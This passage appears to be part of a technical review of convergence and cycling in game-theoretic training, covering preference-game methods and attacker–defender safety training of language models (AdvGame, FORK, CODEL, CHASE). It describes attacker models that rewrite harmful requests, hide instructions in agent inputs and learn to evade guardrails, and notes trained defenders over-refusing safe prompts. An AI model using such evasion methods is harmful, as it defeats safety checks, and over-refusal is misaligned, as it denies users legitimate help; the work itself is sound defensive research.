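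Best-reply cycles were very common in complicated or competitive games. With 10 options per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs (−1 would be zero-sum), 97.3 percent of games had at least one cycle. With 30 options per player and unrelated payoffs, 84 percent did. Of all the games in this second group, 36 percent had no pure Nash equilibrium and 48 percent had both a cycle and a pure equilibrium. In games with both, where the learners ended up could depend on where they started.

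These figures describe games with random payoffs, but the payoffs in training games are not random. For example, two similar attacks will usually do about equally well against the same defender. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that games people design may be unusual, and ask why such games would lack cycles, if they do. Their count makes it reasonable to start by expecting cycles in a competitive game with many options, but it cannot be used to estimate the probability that a particular pair of language models will oscillate.

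## Convergence of the average and convergence of the final model

Even when two learners circle an equilibrium forever, their average behaviour over the run may approach it. But developers usually deploy the last version of a model, not an average of all its versions, so they need training rules under which the last version also converges.

### Low regret and the time average

A learner's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single fixed behaviour would have earned against the same sequence of opponents. Take a zero-sum game in which both learners choose probabilities over a fixed list of options. The score $f(x,y)$ is then bilinear. After $T$ rounds the two regrets are

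$$R_1 = \sum_t f(x_t,y_t) - \min_x \sum_t f(x,y_t), \qquad R_2 = \max_y \sum_t f(x_t,y) - \sum_t f(x_t,y_t).$$

In the sum of the two, the scores that the learners actually obtained cancel. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the time averages. Because $f$ is linear in each argument, $\sum_t f(x_t,y)$ equals $T f(\bar x,y)$, and likewise for the other side. So

$$R_1 + R_2 = T\left[\max_y f(\bar x,y) - \min_x f(x,\bar y)\right] = T\,\mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

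The duality gap of the averages is therefore the total regret divided by the number of rounds, $T$. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for networks of zero-sum games with many players. Several standard learning rules keep a learner's regret below a constant times $\sqrt T$ whatever the opponent does. If both learners use such rules, the gap of their averages shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$.

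The six-round example of the attacker and the filter illustrates this. Both story shares average exactly 50 percent, so the gap of the averages is zero. Each round's score is the attack success rate after the filter's step, and the six scores add up to 264 percentage points. Any fixed story share would have given the attacker 300, so its regret is 36. The filter's regret is −36, because reacting to the attacker's newest move lets it do better than any fixed split would have.

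The proof does not restrict the last iterate. Cai and colleagues also use a stricter measure, dynamic regret, which compares a learner's behaviour in each round with the best behaviour for that round. The two learners' dynamic regrets add up to the sum of the duality gaps of the individual rounds. In the example, this sum grows by 2.4 every lap, while ordinary regret adds up to zero. The learners that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied also have low regret and orbits that keep returning. Outside zero-sum games, the two scores no longer cancel, and in Shapley's game even the averages keep circling.

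### Deploying one model

Suppose the developer stops training after round 4 and deploys the filter. It gives stories 20 percent of its attention, so an attacker who sends only stories gets through 80 percent of the time. Stopping one round earlier would have given an evenly divided filter and a worst case of 50 percent. The training score does not reveal this weakness, because the attacker's success rate at the end of round 4 is 32 percent, the lowest in the run.

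The developer could deploy the average by keeping all six filters and picking one at random for each request. An attacker who cannot tell which filter is in use then succeeds at most half the time. This is rarely practical for large language models. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call it prohibitive to store and run every past version of a model.

The proof applies to the average of the saved networks' probabilities. Averaging their weights instead would take less computation, but it can give a different result because a network's probabilities are not linear in its weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its story share is $1/(1+e^{-ab})$. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 98 percent, but their average, (0, 0), gives 50 percent.

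Weight averaging works better on versions with similar weights, because a network's outputs are nearly linear in its weights over a short enough distance. The averaged network then behaves much like the average of the networks. However, versions that close together may cover only a small part of the cycle, in which case their average lies near the cycle rather than near its centre.

Cai and colleagues found a way to make the average the thing that the learners actually play. Each learner runs an ordinary low-regret method in private, which proposes $x_1, x_2, \dots$, but at round $t$ it plays the average of the proposals so far. The payoffs it then observes, $\bar u_t$, list what each of its options would earn against the opponents' averages. The private method needs $u_t$, the payoffs against the opponents' latest proposals. Linearity makes $\bar u_t$ the average of $u_1,\dots,u_t$, so the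 learner can work it out:

$$u_t = t\,\bar u_t - \sum_{k<t}u_k.$$

The private methods therefore run exactly as they would if their choices were played openly, and the last iterate of the new procedure is the average of the old one's iterates. With a good private method, for two players with 1,000 options each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees that neither can gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy after about 2,800 rounds.

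This requires that payoffs be linear in each side's probabilities and that every player follow the procedure. Each learner must also see what all of its options would have earned. If it sees only the payoff of the option it tried, it has to estimate the rest, and the formula multiplies any error in $\bar u_t$ by $t$. Cai and colleagues' guarantee then weakens to roughly $T^{-1/5}$, so a tenfold improvement takes 100,000 times as many rounds. Neural networks again pose a difficulty, because the learner would have to play an average of behaviours, which a single network with averaged weights does not provide.

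### Looking one step ahead

Other methods change the update itself. Extragradient applies the gradients found at the trial point from where the learners started, which in the $xy$ game means

$$x' = x_t - hy_t, \qquad y' = y_t + hx_t,$$
$$x_{t+1} = x_t - hy', \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + hx'.$$

Substituting the first line into the second gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-h^2)x_t - hy_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = (1-h^2)y_t + hx_t.$$

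After squaring and adding, the mixed terms cancel, and the squared distance from the equilibrium changes by the factor

$$(1-h^2)^2 + h^2 = 1 - h^2 + h^4.$$

This is below 1 for every step size between 0 and 1. With $h = 0.1$, a thousand steps reduce the learners' distance from the equilibrium to about 0.7 percent of its starting value, whereas simultaneous gradient steps would increase it.

The trial step helps because each learner responds to where its opponent is heading, which produces the extra term $-h^2x_t$. An ordinary simultaneous step on the damped game gives the same formulas when the damping strength $\mu$ equals $h$. Extragradient therefore adds damping as strong as the step size, so smaller steps add weaker damping. Over the same training time, 10,000 steps of 0.01 only bring the learners to about 61 percent of their starting distance.

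Each extragradient step needs two gradients. With language models that means two rounds of sampling and judging text. Optimistic updates need only one, because they use the previous gradient to guess how the current one is about to change:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

For step sizes up to one half, the squared distance soon shrinks by a factor of $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt{1-4h^2})$ per step. At $h = 0.1$ the factor is 0.9899, compared with 0.9901 for extragradient, so the learners converge at almost the same speed using half as many gradients. However, the limit on the step size is tighter, about 0.58 instead of 1.

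Both ideas are old. Cai and colleagues trace extragradient to 1976 and the optimistic method to 1980, but researchers only established how fast the last iterates converge in 2022. For learners that choose probabilities, the usual version is optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the most recent payoffs twice:

$$x_t[i] \propto \exp\Big(\eta\Big(\sum_{k<t}u_k[i] + u_{t-1}[i]\Big)\Big).$$

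The private method behind the figure of 2,800 rounds produces averages that converge quickly. But its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly in badly behaved games, as Cai and several co-authors showed in 2024.

### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Another way to add damping is to charge each learner for moving away from a fixed reference. In the damped game the reference was the origin, which happened to be the equilibrium. In practice nobody knows where the equilibrium is, so put the reference at some other point $(a,b)$:

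$$f(x,y) = xy + \frac{\mu}{2}(x-a)^2 - \frac{\mu}{2}(y-b)^2.$$

The learners still spiral in at the same rate as before, but to a different point. Setting both gradients to zero shows that the new equilibrium lies at

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}$$

times the reference's distance from the old one. With $\mu = 0.1$ the bias is about 10 percent of that distance. A weaker penalty reduces the bias but also slows the convergence.

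Moving the reference removes this trade-off. Once the learners have settled, the point they reached becomes the new reference, and they train again. Each move multiplies the remaining distance by the same fraction, so with $\mu = 0.1$ three moves reduce it to about a thousandth. With $\mu = 1$ the same reduction takes 20 moves, but the learners settle much faster after each one.

This is the proximal-point method, and extragradient turns out to be a cheap approximation of it. If $h = 1/\mu$, one exact move multiplies the squared distance by

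$$\frac{1}{1+h^2} = 1 - h^2 + h^4 - h^6 + \cdots,$$

whose first three terms are the extragradient factor.

Training with language models usually includes a reference penalty anyway, to keep the text readable and the model close to its original abilities. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Some bias towards the reference is therefore deliberate. It is an error only if the developer wants the equilibrium of the original game rather than that of the penalised one.

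### Training on preferences that may be cyclic

Much of the recent work on last-iterate convergence for language models concerns human preferences. The standard approach gives every response a single score, which assumes that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. In a population, however, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

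Nash learning from human feedback treats this as a zero-sum game. Two copies of the model each produce a response, and the payoff is the probability that people prefer one to the other. An equilibrium model wins at least half the time against any other model. In the example, the equilibrium model gives each answer a third of the time.

It is unclear how much cycles matter in real preference data. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a preference model that adds a cyclic part to the usual score. It predicted preferences somewhat better than models with only one of the two parts. The gain was 1.23 percent for one small model on a standard benchmark. They then trained language models on the score first, to establish general quality, and gradually added the cyclic part, which can make learners circle.

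Zhou and colleagues applied extragradient to the penalised preference game. Their method, EGPO, gives each possible response $y$ its own parameter $\theta_y$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Let $P\pi$ list each response's win rate against the policy $\pi$. If $\pi'$ is the policy after the trial step, the full step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)\theta_t + \eta\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta P\pi'.$$

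With exact win rates, the bound on the last policy's KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium is multiplied by $1-\eta\beta$ at every step. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the win rates adds a term of $4\sigma^2\log(3n)/\beta$ for $n$ possible responses, which does not shrink with more steps. Halving the penalty strength $\beta$ doubles this term.

A tabular policy has a separate parameter for every response, which no language model has. Even for tabular policies, the guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. To bring the gap in the original game below 0.01 with 1,000 responses, Zhou and colleagues' recipe sets $\beta$ at about 0.00036 and $\eta$ at no more than about 0.0005. The bound then takes about 5.5 million steps to fall by 63 percent. The theory also draws pairs of responses uniformly from all possible pairs. For text, this would mostly produce nonsense, so Zhou and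 colleagues approximated it in their experiments by sampling at a high temperature.

In the EGPO experiments, Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, was trained for ten passes over a set of prompts. EGPO's best versions won about 77 percent of comparisons with the reference model, against about 73 percent for the best rival. They also beat every rival method in direct comparisons, by margins from under one point to 24 points. The preference model that supplied the training signal also judged the comparisons. One rival beat another head to head despite doing slightly worse against the reference model, which hints at non-transitivity but is not a full cycle, because both rivals beat the reference.

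Chen, Zhou and colleagues showed in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (December 2025) that optimistic multiplicative weights needs no penalty to converge in some preference games. After an initial stage in which the learner may oscillate, the last iterate approaches an equilibrium of the original game at a steady exponential rate. This is consistent with the earlier result that the method can be arbitrarily slow, because the rate depends on the game.

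Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes a tabular policy, exact win rates and an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. The last condition is implausible for text, because a response that loses to every other response cannot be part of any equilibrium, and most strings of words are presumably close to that. The guaranteed rate of convergence is also proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With 1,000 responses, that probability is at most 0.001 and its cube at most a billionth. Chen and colleagues believe that their bounds are loose, and the method converged steadily in their tabular tests with 10 options. It also outperformed the methods they compared it with in tests using small neural networks and 100 options. They lacked the computing power to try it on a language model.

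In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) went beyond tabular policies. They first analysed plain gradient training of a model against itself and proved that the last iterate converges if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. They do not know whether this condition is necessary or only a limitation of the proof, but in their small experiments the method did not improve steadily when the penalty was weak.

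The remedy is to add a second penalty for moving away from the previous solution, and to update that solution as training proceeds. The total penalty is then strong at every stage, so the condition is no longer needed. The original reference stays fixed, so the learners still converge to the penalised equilibrium, with its bias. COMAL, a related method, moves the reference itself and is designed to reach the equilibrium of the original game.

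The proof assumes that the set of responses is finite and that the policy's gradient vanishes only near a best response, up to an approximation error. Tabular policies and one richer class meet the gradient condition, but Tiapkin and colleagues do not show that language models do. Their practical version, Nash Prox, also replaces the stages with an exponential moving average of the weights. This average moves a small fraction of the way towards the current weights at every step and serves as the second anchor.

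On a synthetic problem with a neural network, Nash Prox came closer to equilibrium than EGPO, whose trial step was not enough to stabilise training. With Gemma 3 4B, Nash Prox won 56 percent of comparisons with Online IPO, which lacks the second anchor, and 53 percent with Online DPO, another common method. A separate, much larger model judged these comparisons, so the results are less likely than Zhou and colleagues' to reflect a model learning the quirks of the judge it trained with. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO out of the Gemma comparisons because it was too slow.

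| Method | Where the last iterate goes | What the proof assumes | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO (Zhou and colleagues) | Penalised equilibrium, or near the original one if the penalty is tiny | Tabular policy, uniform sampling of responses | Gemma 2 2B |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights (Chen and colleagues) | Original equilibrium | Tabular policy, exact win rates, an equilibrium that uses every response | Small networks |
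| Playing the average (Cai and colleagues) | Original equilibrium | Tabular policy, linear payoffs, every player follows the procedure | None |
| Proximal point (Tiapkin and colleagues) | Penalised equilibrium | Finite list of responses, well-behaved gradients | Gemma 3 4B, with an approximate version |

The language-model experiments show that some of these methods train better models than competing methods do. This is compatible with the theory but does not test it, because none of the experiments measured the distance to equilibrium, which would have required searching for a best response.

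### AdvGame

Moving averages also appear in the attacker–defender setting. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method developed at Meta that trains two separate language models at the same time. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless seed request and rewrites it twice. A judge model discards rewrites that change the meaning. The defender sees only the rewrites and answers each one twice, and the judge picks the better answer in each pair.

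The defender should deflect when the seed is harmful, offering safe related information instead of complying, and help when the seed is harmless. The attacker tries to make the defender comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones. Paulus and colleagues deliberately avoided a zero-sum payoff, under which the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

Both models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred text more likely and rejected text less likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The judge compares the attacker's two prompts using the defender's better answer to each. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly improved defender, which is a kind of look-ahead.

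Paulus and colleagues generate the training data with moving averages of the models' weights rather than with the current models, and their method returns these averages as the final models. They give the decay rate as 0.95, which usually means that the average covers about the last 20 steps. But their printed formula applies the 0.95 to the newest weights, which would make the average almost identical to the current model.

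On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame greatly reduced the attack success rate on three sets of ready-made attacks. Paulus and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
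| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Current models generate the data | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The defender also resisted attacks that adapt to it. Two methods that write readable attacks, PAIR and TAP, succeeded 7 and 10 percent of the time, compared with 45 and 49 percent against the original model. A third, GCG, which produces unreadable strings, still succeeded 25 percent of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the defender became clearly less helpful, as its compliance with harmless requests that resemble attacks fell from 99 to 70 percent.

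Removing the moving averages did more damage than any other change. There are several reasons to doubt that the averages had been damping a cycle between attacker and defender.

To begin with, a moving average of the opponent does not damp the $xy$ game. Let each learner respond to an average $X$ or $Y$ of the other's past positions:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -Y, \quad \frac{dy}{dt} = X, \quad \frac{dX}{dt} = \gamma(x-X), \quad \frac{dY}{dt} = \gamma(y-Y).$$

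Training each learner against a moving average of its opponent makes the orbit grow, because the average lags behind the opponent and so acts like a delay. If the average updates at rate $\gamma$, the growth rate is the larger real part among the roots of $\lambda^2+\gamma\lambda-i\gamma=0$, which is positive for every $\gamma$. Even a memory of 0.1 time units makes the orbit grow by about 84 percent a lap. Pulling each learner towards its own moving average instead damps the orbit, at a rate of about $k/(1+\gamma^2)$ for a weak pull of strength $k$. Nash Prox uses its average this way. AdvGame uses its averages to generate data, while the penalty still uses the original model as its reference.

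AdvGame may also have no cycle to damp. Paulus and colleagues show that with tabular policies, the defender's best answer to a given prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. The attacker must adapt to the defender, but the defender need not adapt to the attacker, so the two cannot cycle. However, the argument assumes that the defender knows the seed request, which the real defender never sees. If the same wording can disguise both a harmful and a harmless request, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses it for each. A real network also uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to resist one kind of attack may weaken it against another. Cycles are therefore possible in AdvGame, but the tabular theory gives no reason to expect them.

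Results with a different learning rule also suggest that moving averages do not help mainly by damping a cycle created by the payoffs. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method designed for data from the current model, reached 14.9 percent on HarmBench and 22.3 percent on WildJailbreak when the current models generated the data. With moving averages, these figures worsened to 33.6 and 55.6 percent, whereas damping a cycle should have improved them. This evidence is not decisive, because outdated data may harm GRPO more than any damping helps it, but it does show that the benefit of averaging depends on the learning rule.

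Paulus and colleagues make the more modest claim that training on data from the current model can make it overfit to recent changes, and that averaging smooths the updates. This explanation fits the evidence better than a damped cycle does. Some of the benefit may come from returning averaged weights at the end, since the comparison changed both the data source and the returned model at once.

Two more runs would help separate these explanations. The first would remove the moving averages while keeping the attacker fixed. If attack success still rose to around 20 percent on HarmBench and 50 percent on WildJailbreak, a two-sided cycle could not be the cause. The second would generate data from the current models but return an average of their weights, which would show how much of the gain comes from the final averaging alone.

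## What a score against a changing opponent measures

AdvGame tested the defender from every training variant against the same attacks, so the attacks' success rates can be compared across variants. Scores recorded during training are not comparable because the attacker changes between rounds. If the round 2 attacker and the round 8 attacker each succeed 30 percent of the time, the defenders they faced may still be very different.

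A learner's relative score is its result against its current opponent. Its absolute skill is its result against a fixed set of opponents or tests, preferably ones that neither learner has trained on.

### Two runs with the same score curve

Suppose an attacker and a defender take turns updating, and the attack success rate is 70 percent after every attacker update and 30 percent after every defender update. At least two kinds of training run can produce this pattern.

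In run A, both sides keep improving. Every version of the attacker and defender has a skill level. At equal skill, an attack succeeds half the time, and each point of advantage multiplies the attacker's odds of success by 7/3. The original defender has skill 0. The first attacker reaches 1, the defender responds by reaching 2, the attacker reaches 3, and so on. The side that updated last therefore leads by one point.

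In run B, neither side makes lasting progress. Both choose among three strategies that beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors. An attack succeeds 70 percent of the time if the attacker's strategy beats the defender's, 30 percent if it loses and 50 percent if the two match. The sides take turns switching to the best response to the opponent's latest strategy. The defender starts with rock. The attacker switches to paper, the defender to scissors, the attacker to rock, the defender to paper, the attacker to scissors, and the defender back to rock.

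The score curve is 70, 30, 70, 30, 70, 30, 70 in both runs. Swinging scores like those in *PopuLoRA* could therefore come from either kind. To tell them apart, an experimenter can save every version and fill in a cross-play matrix, a table of scores for every attacker against every defender. Here are the attack success rates for run A, in percent, with the scores from the training curve in bold:

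| Run A | Defender 0 | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **70** | **30** | 7 | 1 |
| Attacker 2 | 93 | **70** | **30** | 7 |
| Attacker 3 | 99 | 93 | **70** | **30** |
| Attacker 4 | over 99 | 99 | 93 | **70** |

And for run B:

| Run B | Defender 0 (rock) | Defender 1 (scissors) | Defender 2 (paper) | Defender 3 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 (paper) | **70** | **30** | 50 | 70 |
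| Attacker 2 (rock) | 50 | **70** | **30** | 50 |
| Attacker 3 (scissors) | 30 | 50 | **70** | **30** |
| Attacker 4 (paper) | 70 | 30 | 50 | **70** |

Runs A and B have the same scores in the seven bold cells and different scores in the other nine. In run A, each new attacker does better than the last against every defender. In run B, the third attacker does worse against the original defender than the first attacker did, and the fourth attacker's row is identical to the first's.

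Averages lose some of this information. In run A, the four attackers' average success rate falls from about 90 percent against the original defender to 27 percent against the last. In run B, every defender averages 50 percent across the three strategies, so only the individual cells show the circle.

### Skill and circles in the same game

Researchers who evolved competing programs met this problem in the 1990s. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations. These tests fill in the lower left of the matrix, which is enough to tell the two runs apart. In run A, attacker 4 beats all the earlier defenders, but in run B it loses to one and draws with another.

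A learner that beats old opponents may still lose to new ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019), following earlier work by Miconi, distinguish local progress against current opponents, historical progress against past ones, and global progress against opponents the learner has never met. Run A's matrix shows only historical progress. Simione and Nolfi write that earlier competitive experiments had shown no evidence of long-term global progress, and that the learners most often kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

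Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, reproduced such failures in three simple games played with numbers. In a game of this kind, each strategy is a pair of numbers. Two strategies compete on the number where they differ least, and the larger value wins. Then (2, 9) beats (6, 8) on the second number, (6, 8) beats (3, 6) on the second, and (3, 6) beats (2, 9) on the first, so the three form a cycle. But (12, 19) beats all three. Learners in this game can improve without limit, cycle, or do both at once. Watson and Pollack also found that strategies with several dimensions can cause oscillation even without such a cycle.

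In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) call these two components transitive strength and cyclic, or non-transitive, strength. Transitive strength is a strategy's level of skill, where higher-level strategies beat lower-level ones. Cyclic strength is how much strategies at the same level beat one another in cycles.

Their definitions assume that both players choose from the same strategies. Where this is not so, they have the players meet twice with the roles swapped. An attacker and a defender fit this scheme if each saved pair counts as one strategy. Let $s(i,j)$ be the success rate of attacker $i$ against defender $j$. Pair $i$ then beats pair $j$ when

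$$s(i,j) - s(j,i) > 0.$$

In run A, pair 2 beats pair 1 by about 63 points, pair 3 beats pair 2 by about 63, and pair 3 beats pair 1 by about 91. In run B, pair 2 beats pair 1 by 20 points, pair 3 beats pair 2 by 20, and pair 1 beats pair 3 by 20.

Czarnecki and colleagues measure both kinds of strength with Nash clustering. It finds an equilibrium of all the available strategies, groups the ones the equilibrium uses, removes them and repeats with the rest. A group's position in the order indicates transitive strength, and its size indicates cyclic strength. The three pairs in run A form three groups of one, while those in run B form one group of three.

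The paper's title refers to the hypothesis that real games are narrow at the top and bottom of the ladder and wide in the middle. Very strong strategies form few circles, and so do strategies that lose to everything, but there are many different strategies of medium strength. Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in nine real games. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 recorded games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where the groups were largest at middling ratings and shrank towards both ends.

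The middle can be very wide. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits through its moves before either side has lost the chance to win. Each of $2^n$ strategies can then encode its own number in its moves, decode the opponent's, and win or lose according to a table agreed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single circle through all $2^n$ strategies in which each beats the next. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues put $n$ at 1,000 or more, so the game contains a circle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. People would rarely play such strategies, but the paper argues that circles can affect training algorithms more than they affect human players.

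They also proved that a pool of opponents can prevent circling in games with this layered structure if every new strategy must beat the whole pool and the pool is at least as large as the lowest layer its members occupy. In run B, no attacker beats all three defenders, so an experimenter who required this would discover the circle at once. It is unknown whether games between attackers and defenders built from language models have the same spinning-top shape, or how large a pool they would need.

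### A cross-play matrix from four rounds

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested every attacker version against every defender version. The defender is a guardrail, a language model that approves or rejects each action that an AI agent proposes. It explains its rejections in messages that the attacker can also read. Training revises a library of written lessons for each side and leaves both models' weights unchanged. Four rounds of training produced four attackers and four revised guardrails. The tests also included the original guardrail, and they used the same 65 pairs of tasks as training.

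The original guardrail let 51.0 percent of attacks succeed, averaged over the attackers. The first revision reduced this to 36.5 percent and the second to 32.7 percent, and the average then stayed between 32.7 and 37.5 percent. The agent also completed more of its legitimate tasks while under attack, 64.1 percent with the second revision compared with 58.1 percent with the original, so the improvement did not come simply from rejecting more.

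The early fall is evidence of historical progress, since in run B the average would have been flat from the start. The later plateau is harder to interpret. Each new attacker still gained against the guardrail it had trained on, but only by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 points, or about one, three and one of the 65 task pairs. No attacker was best against every guardrail. The third did best against the original and the first two revisions, the second did best against the third revision, and the fourth did best against the fourth revision.

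Such reversals are necessary for a cycle but not sufficient, because the best guardrail must also depend on the attacker. The guardrail's second revision had the lowest worst-case attack success rate, 35.9 percent, which came against the third attacker. That attacker succeeded at least 37.5 percent of the time against the original guardrail and the first and third revisions. Unless the fourth revision held that attacker below 35.9 percent, the second revision and the third attacker would be a Nash equilibrium among the saved versions, though a different result on a single task pair could change that.

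Man and colleagues selected the second revision for deployment and tested it on new tasks with a different model as the attacker. With the same agent and guardrail models as in training, attacks succeeded 95.0 percent of the time without a guardrail, 39.3 percent with the original one and 31.1 percent with the co-evolved one. The original guardrail therefore provided most of the protection, and co-evolution added 8.2 points. A guardrail that had learned nothing and gave a fixed refusal message did about as well, with attacks succeeding 30.3 percent of the time, but the agent completed only 58.6 percent of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 68.4 percent with the co-evolved guardrail.

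To prevent cycling, each training round drew opponents from all the saved versions, with more weight on those that exposed current weaknesses. When Man and colleagues used only the latest opponent, attack success on the new tasks was 36.2 percent, which erased 5.1 points of the 8.2-point reduction. The guardrail may have forgotten old attacks, but this result doesn't establish that, because training against an attacker that never learned gave a similar 35.8 percent and each figure comes from a single training run.

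### Freezing one side

When attacks succeed less often, the defender may have improved or the attacker may have stopped finding new attacks. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *CODEL* by freezing each side in turn. Their defender is an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker is a search program that looks for instructions to hide in the data the agent reads.

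| Who learns | Attack success at the start (%) | Later attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4 | 3.2 after ten rounds |
| Defender only | 40.4 | 4.5 within three rounds, then 0.0 |
| Attacker only | 27.3 | 66.2 |

The last row shows that the search program can find much better attacks when the defender does not change, but not that the program still worked well at the end of the joint run. The program chooses where to search partly by how often similar attacks have succeeded, so a defender that blocks nearly every attack also leaves it with little information to guide the search.

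Freezing one side and training the other cannot distinguish run A from run B either, because an attacker in run B would also improve against a permanent rock by switching to paper. This test measures how much one side can gain against a fixed opponent, which is that side's part of the duality gap. Measuring progress requires comparing successive versions from the joint run against the same fixed opponent.

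Of the two trained defenders, the one that faced a fixed set of attacks finished training with an attack success rate of 0.0 percent, while the one that faced a learning attacker finished at 3.2 percent. On held-out tasks, 9.7 percent of attacks succeeded against the first and 4.2 percent against the second, so choosing a defender by its training score would have meant choosing the weaker one.

Yang and colleagues also tested the co-evolved defender on two suites of unseen attacks that adapt to the defence they target. Attacks succeeded 8.1 and 12.4 percent of the time, compared with 18.9 and 17.5 percent against the strongest rival defence. This is good evidence that the final defender is skilled, but little evidence of whether it improved steadily, because a defender that had lost and regained some of its resistance during training could have scored the same.

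The stopping rule also makes cycles harder to detect in the main training runs. Training stops early if attack success stays below 5 percent for five rounds, or below 3 percent on a validation set. If success rates were oscillating slowly, the rule would end the run near a low point.

### When two measures of success disagree

A relative score also depends on what counts as success. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that rewrites harmful requests and a defender based on Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded how often the defender did not refuse and a quality-weighted score, which is zero for a refusal and otherwise rises to 1 as the answer becomes more convincing and specific.

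| Round | Attacks not refused (%) | Quality-weighted score | Defender's score on five other attack methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.479 |
| 1 | 51 | 0.47 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 62 | 0.24 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 76 | 0.22 | 0.115 |

The attacker was winning by the raw rate but losing by the quality-weighted score. Dividing the quality-weighted score by the raw rate gives the average quality of a successful attack, which fell from about 0.92 to 0.39 and then 0.29. Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the attacker could no longer get past the defender while preserving the harmful intent. If so, some of the later successes may have been requests so diluted that answering them did little harm.

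The last column is the best evidence that the defender's skill rose, because none of its training attacks came from those five methods. The researchers ran each method on two sets of prompts, and the score fell from round to round in all ten combinations. But for translation into less common languages on the JailbreakBench prompts, the score after three rounds was 0.104, still above the untrained model's 0.040.

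They also trained a defender in the same way on attacks from one of the five methods, and it made local progress but little global progress. Its score on that method fell by 87 percent on one set of prompts and 72 percent on the other. Its average over all five methods fell by only 29 percent, compared with 43 percent for the first defender trained against the learning attacker.

The defenders may have improved partly by refusing more often. The first-round defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44 percent of 250 safe prompts chosen to resemble unsafe ones. Its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Without the same tests on the later defenders, it is unclear how much of their further improvement came from recognising attacks and how much from refusing more.

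Markasserithodi and colleagues describe the shrinking improvements as the signature of a converging game. But improvements also shrink as an oscillating score nears the bottom of a swing, and any score that approaches zero must fall by less and less.

### What three to ten rounds can rule out

In run B, the defender returns to its starting strategy after three updates. If the CHASE defender had done the same, its third version would have scored about 0.479 on the other attack methods, as the untrained model did, instead of 0.115. FORK's fourth guardrail also stayed well below the original's 51.0 percent. These runs are good evidence against a complete return to the start within three or four rounds.

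Longer cycles remain possible. A defender on a twelve-round cycle could improve for six rounds before getting worse, which would look like steady progress in a run of three or four rounds. CoDeL's ten rounds could show more of such a cycle, but its round-by-round figures are relative scores. Cycles can also accompany real improvement, as in the game with pairs of numbers, and then no version returns to its starting level. A cycle completed within one round would also be missed, since researchers usually save and test the learners only at the end of each round.

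An experimenter needs to see at least two full cycles to recognise a repeating pattern, and nobody knows beforehand how long a cycle will be. In practice this means continuing to train well past the point where the score seems to settle, then checking in the cross-play matrix whether new versions resemble old ones.

### Tests with unfamiliar opponents

A stronger test of the defender's skill would be to train a new attacker from scratch against each saved defender, with the same amount of training each time. Suppose this training is enough to reach skill 5 in run A. The new attackers would then succeed 99, 93, 70 and 30 percent of the time against the four successive defenders. In run B, they would find the winning strategy each time and succeed 70 percent of the time against all four. A falling success rate means that the defenders have become harder to beat, at least for attackers trained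 this way. The same test with the roles reversed would measure the attackers' absolute skill, which the three studies examine much less than the defenders'.

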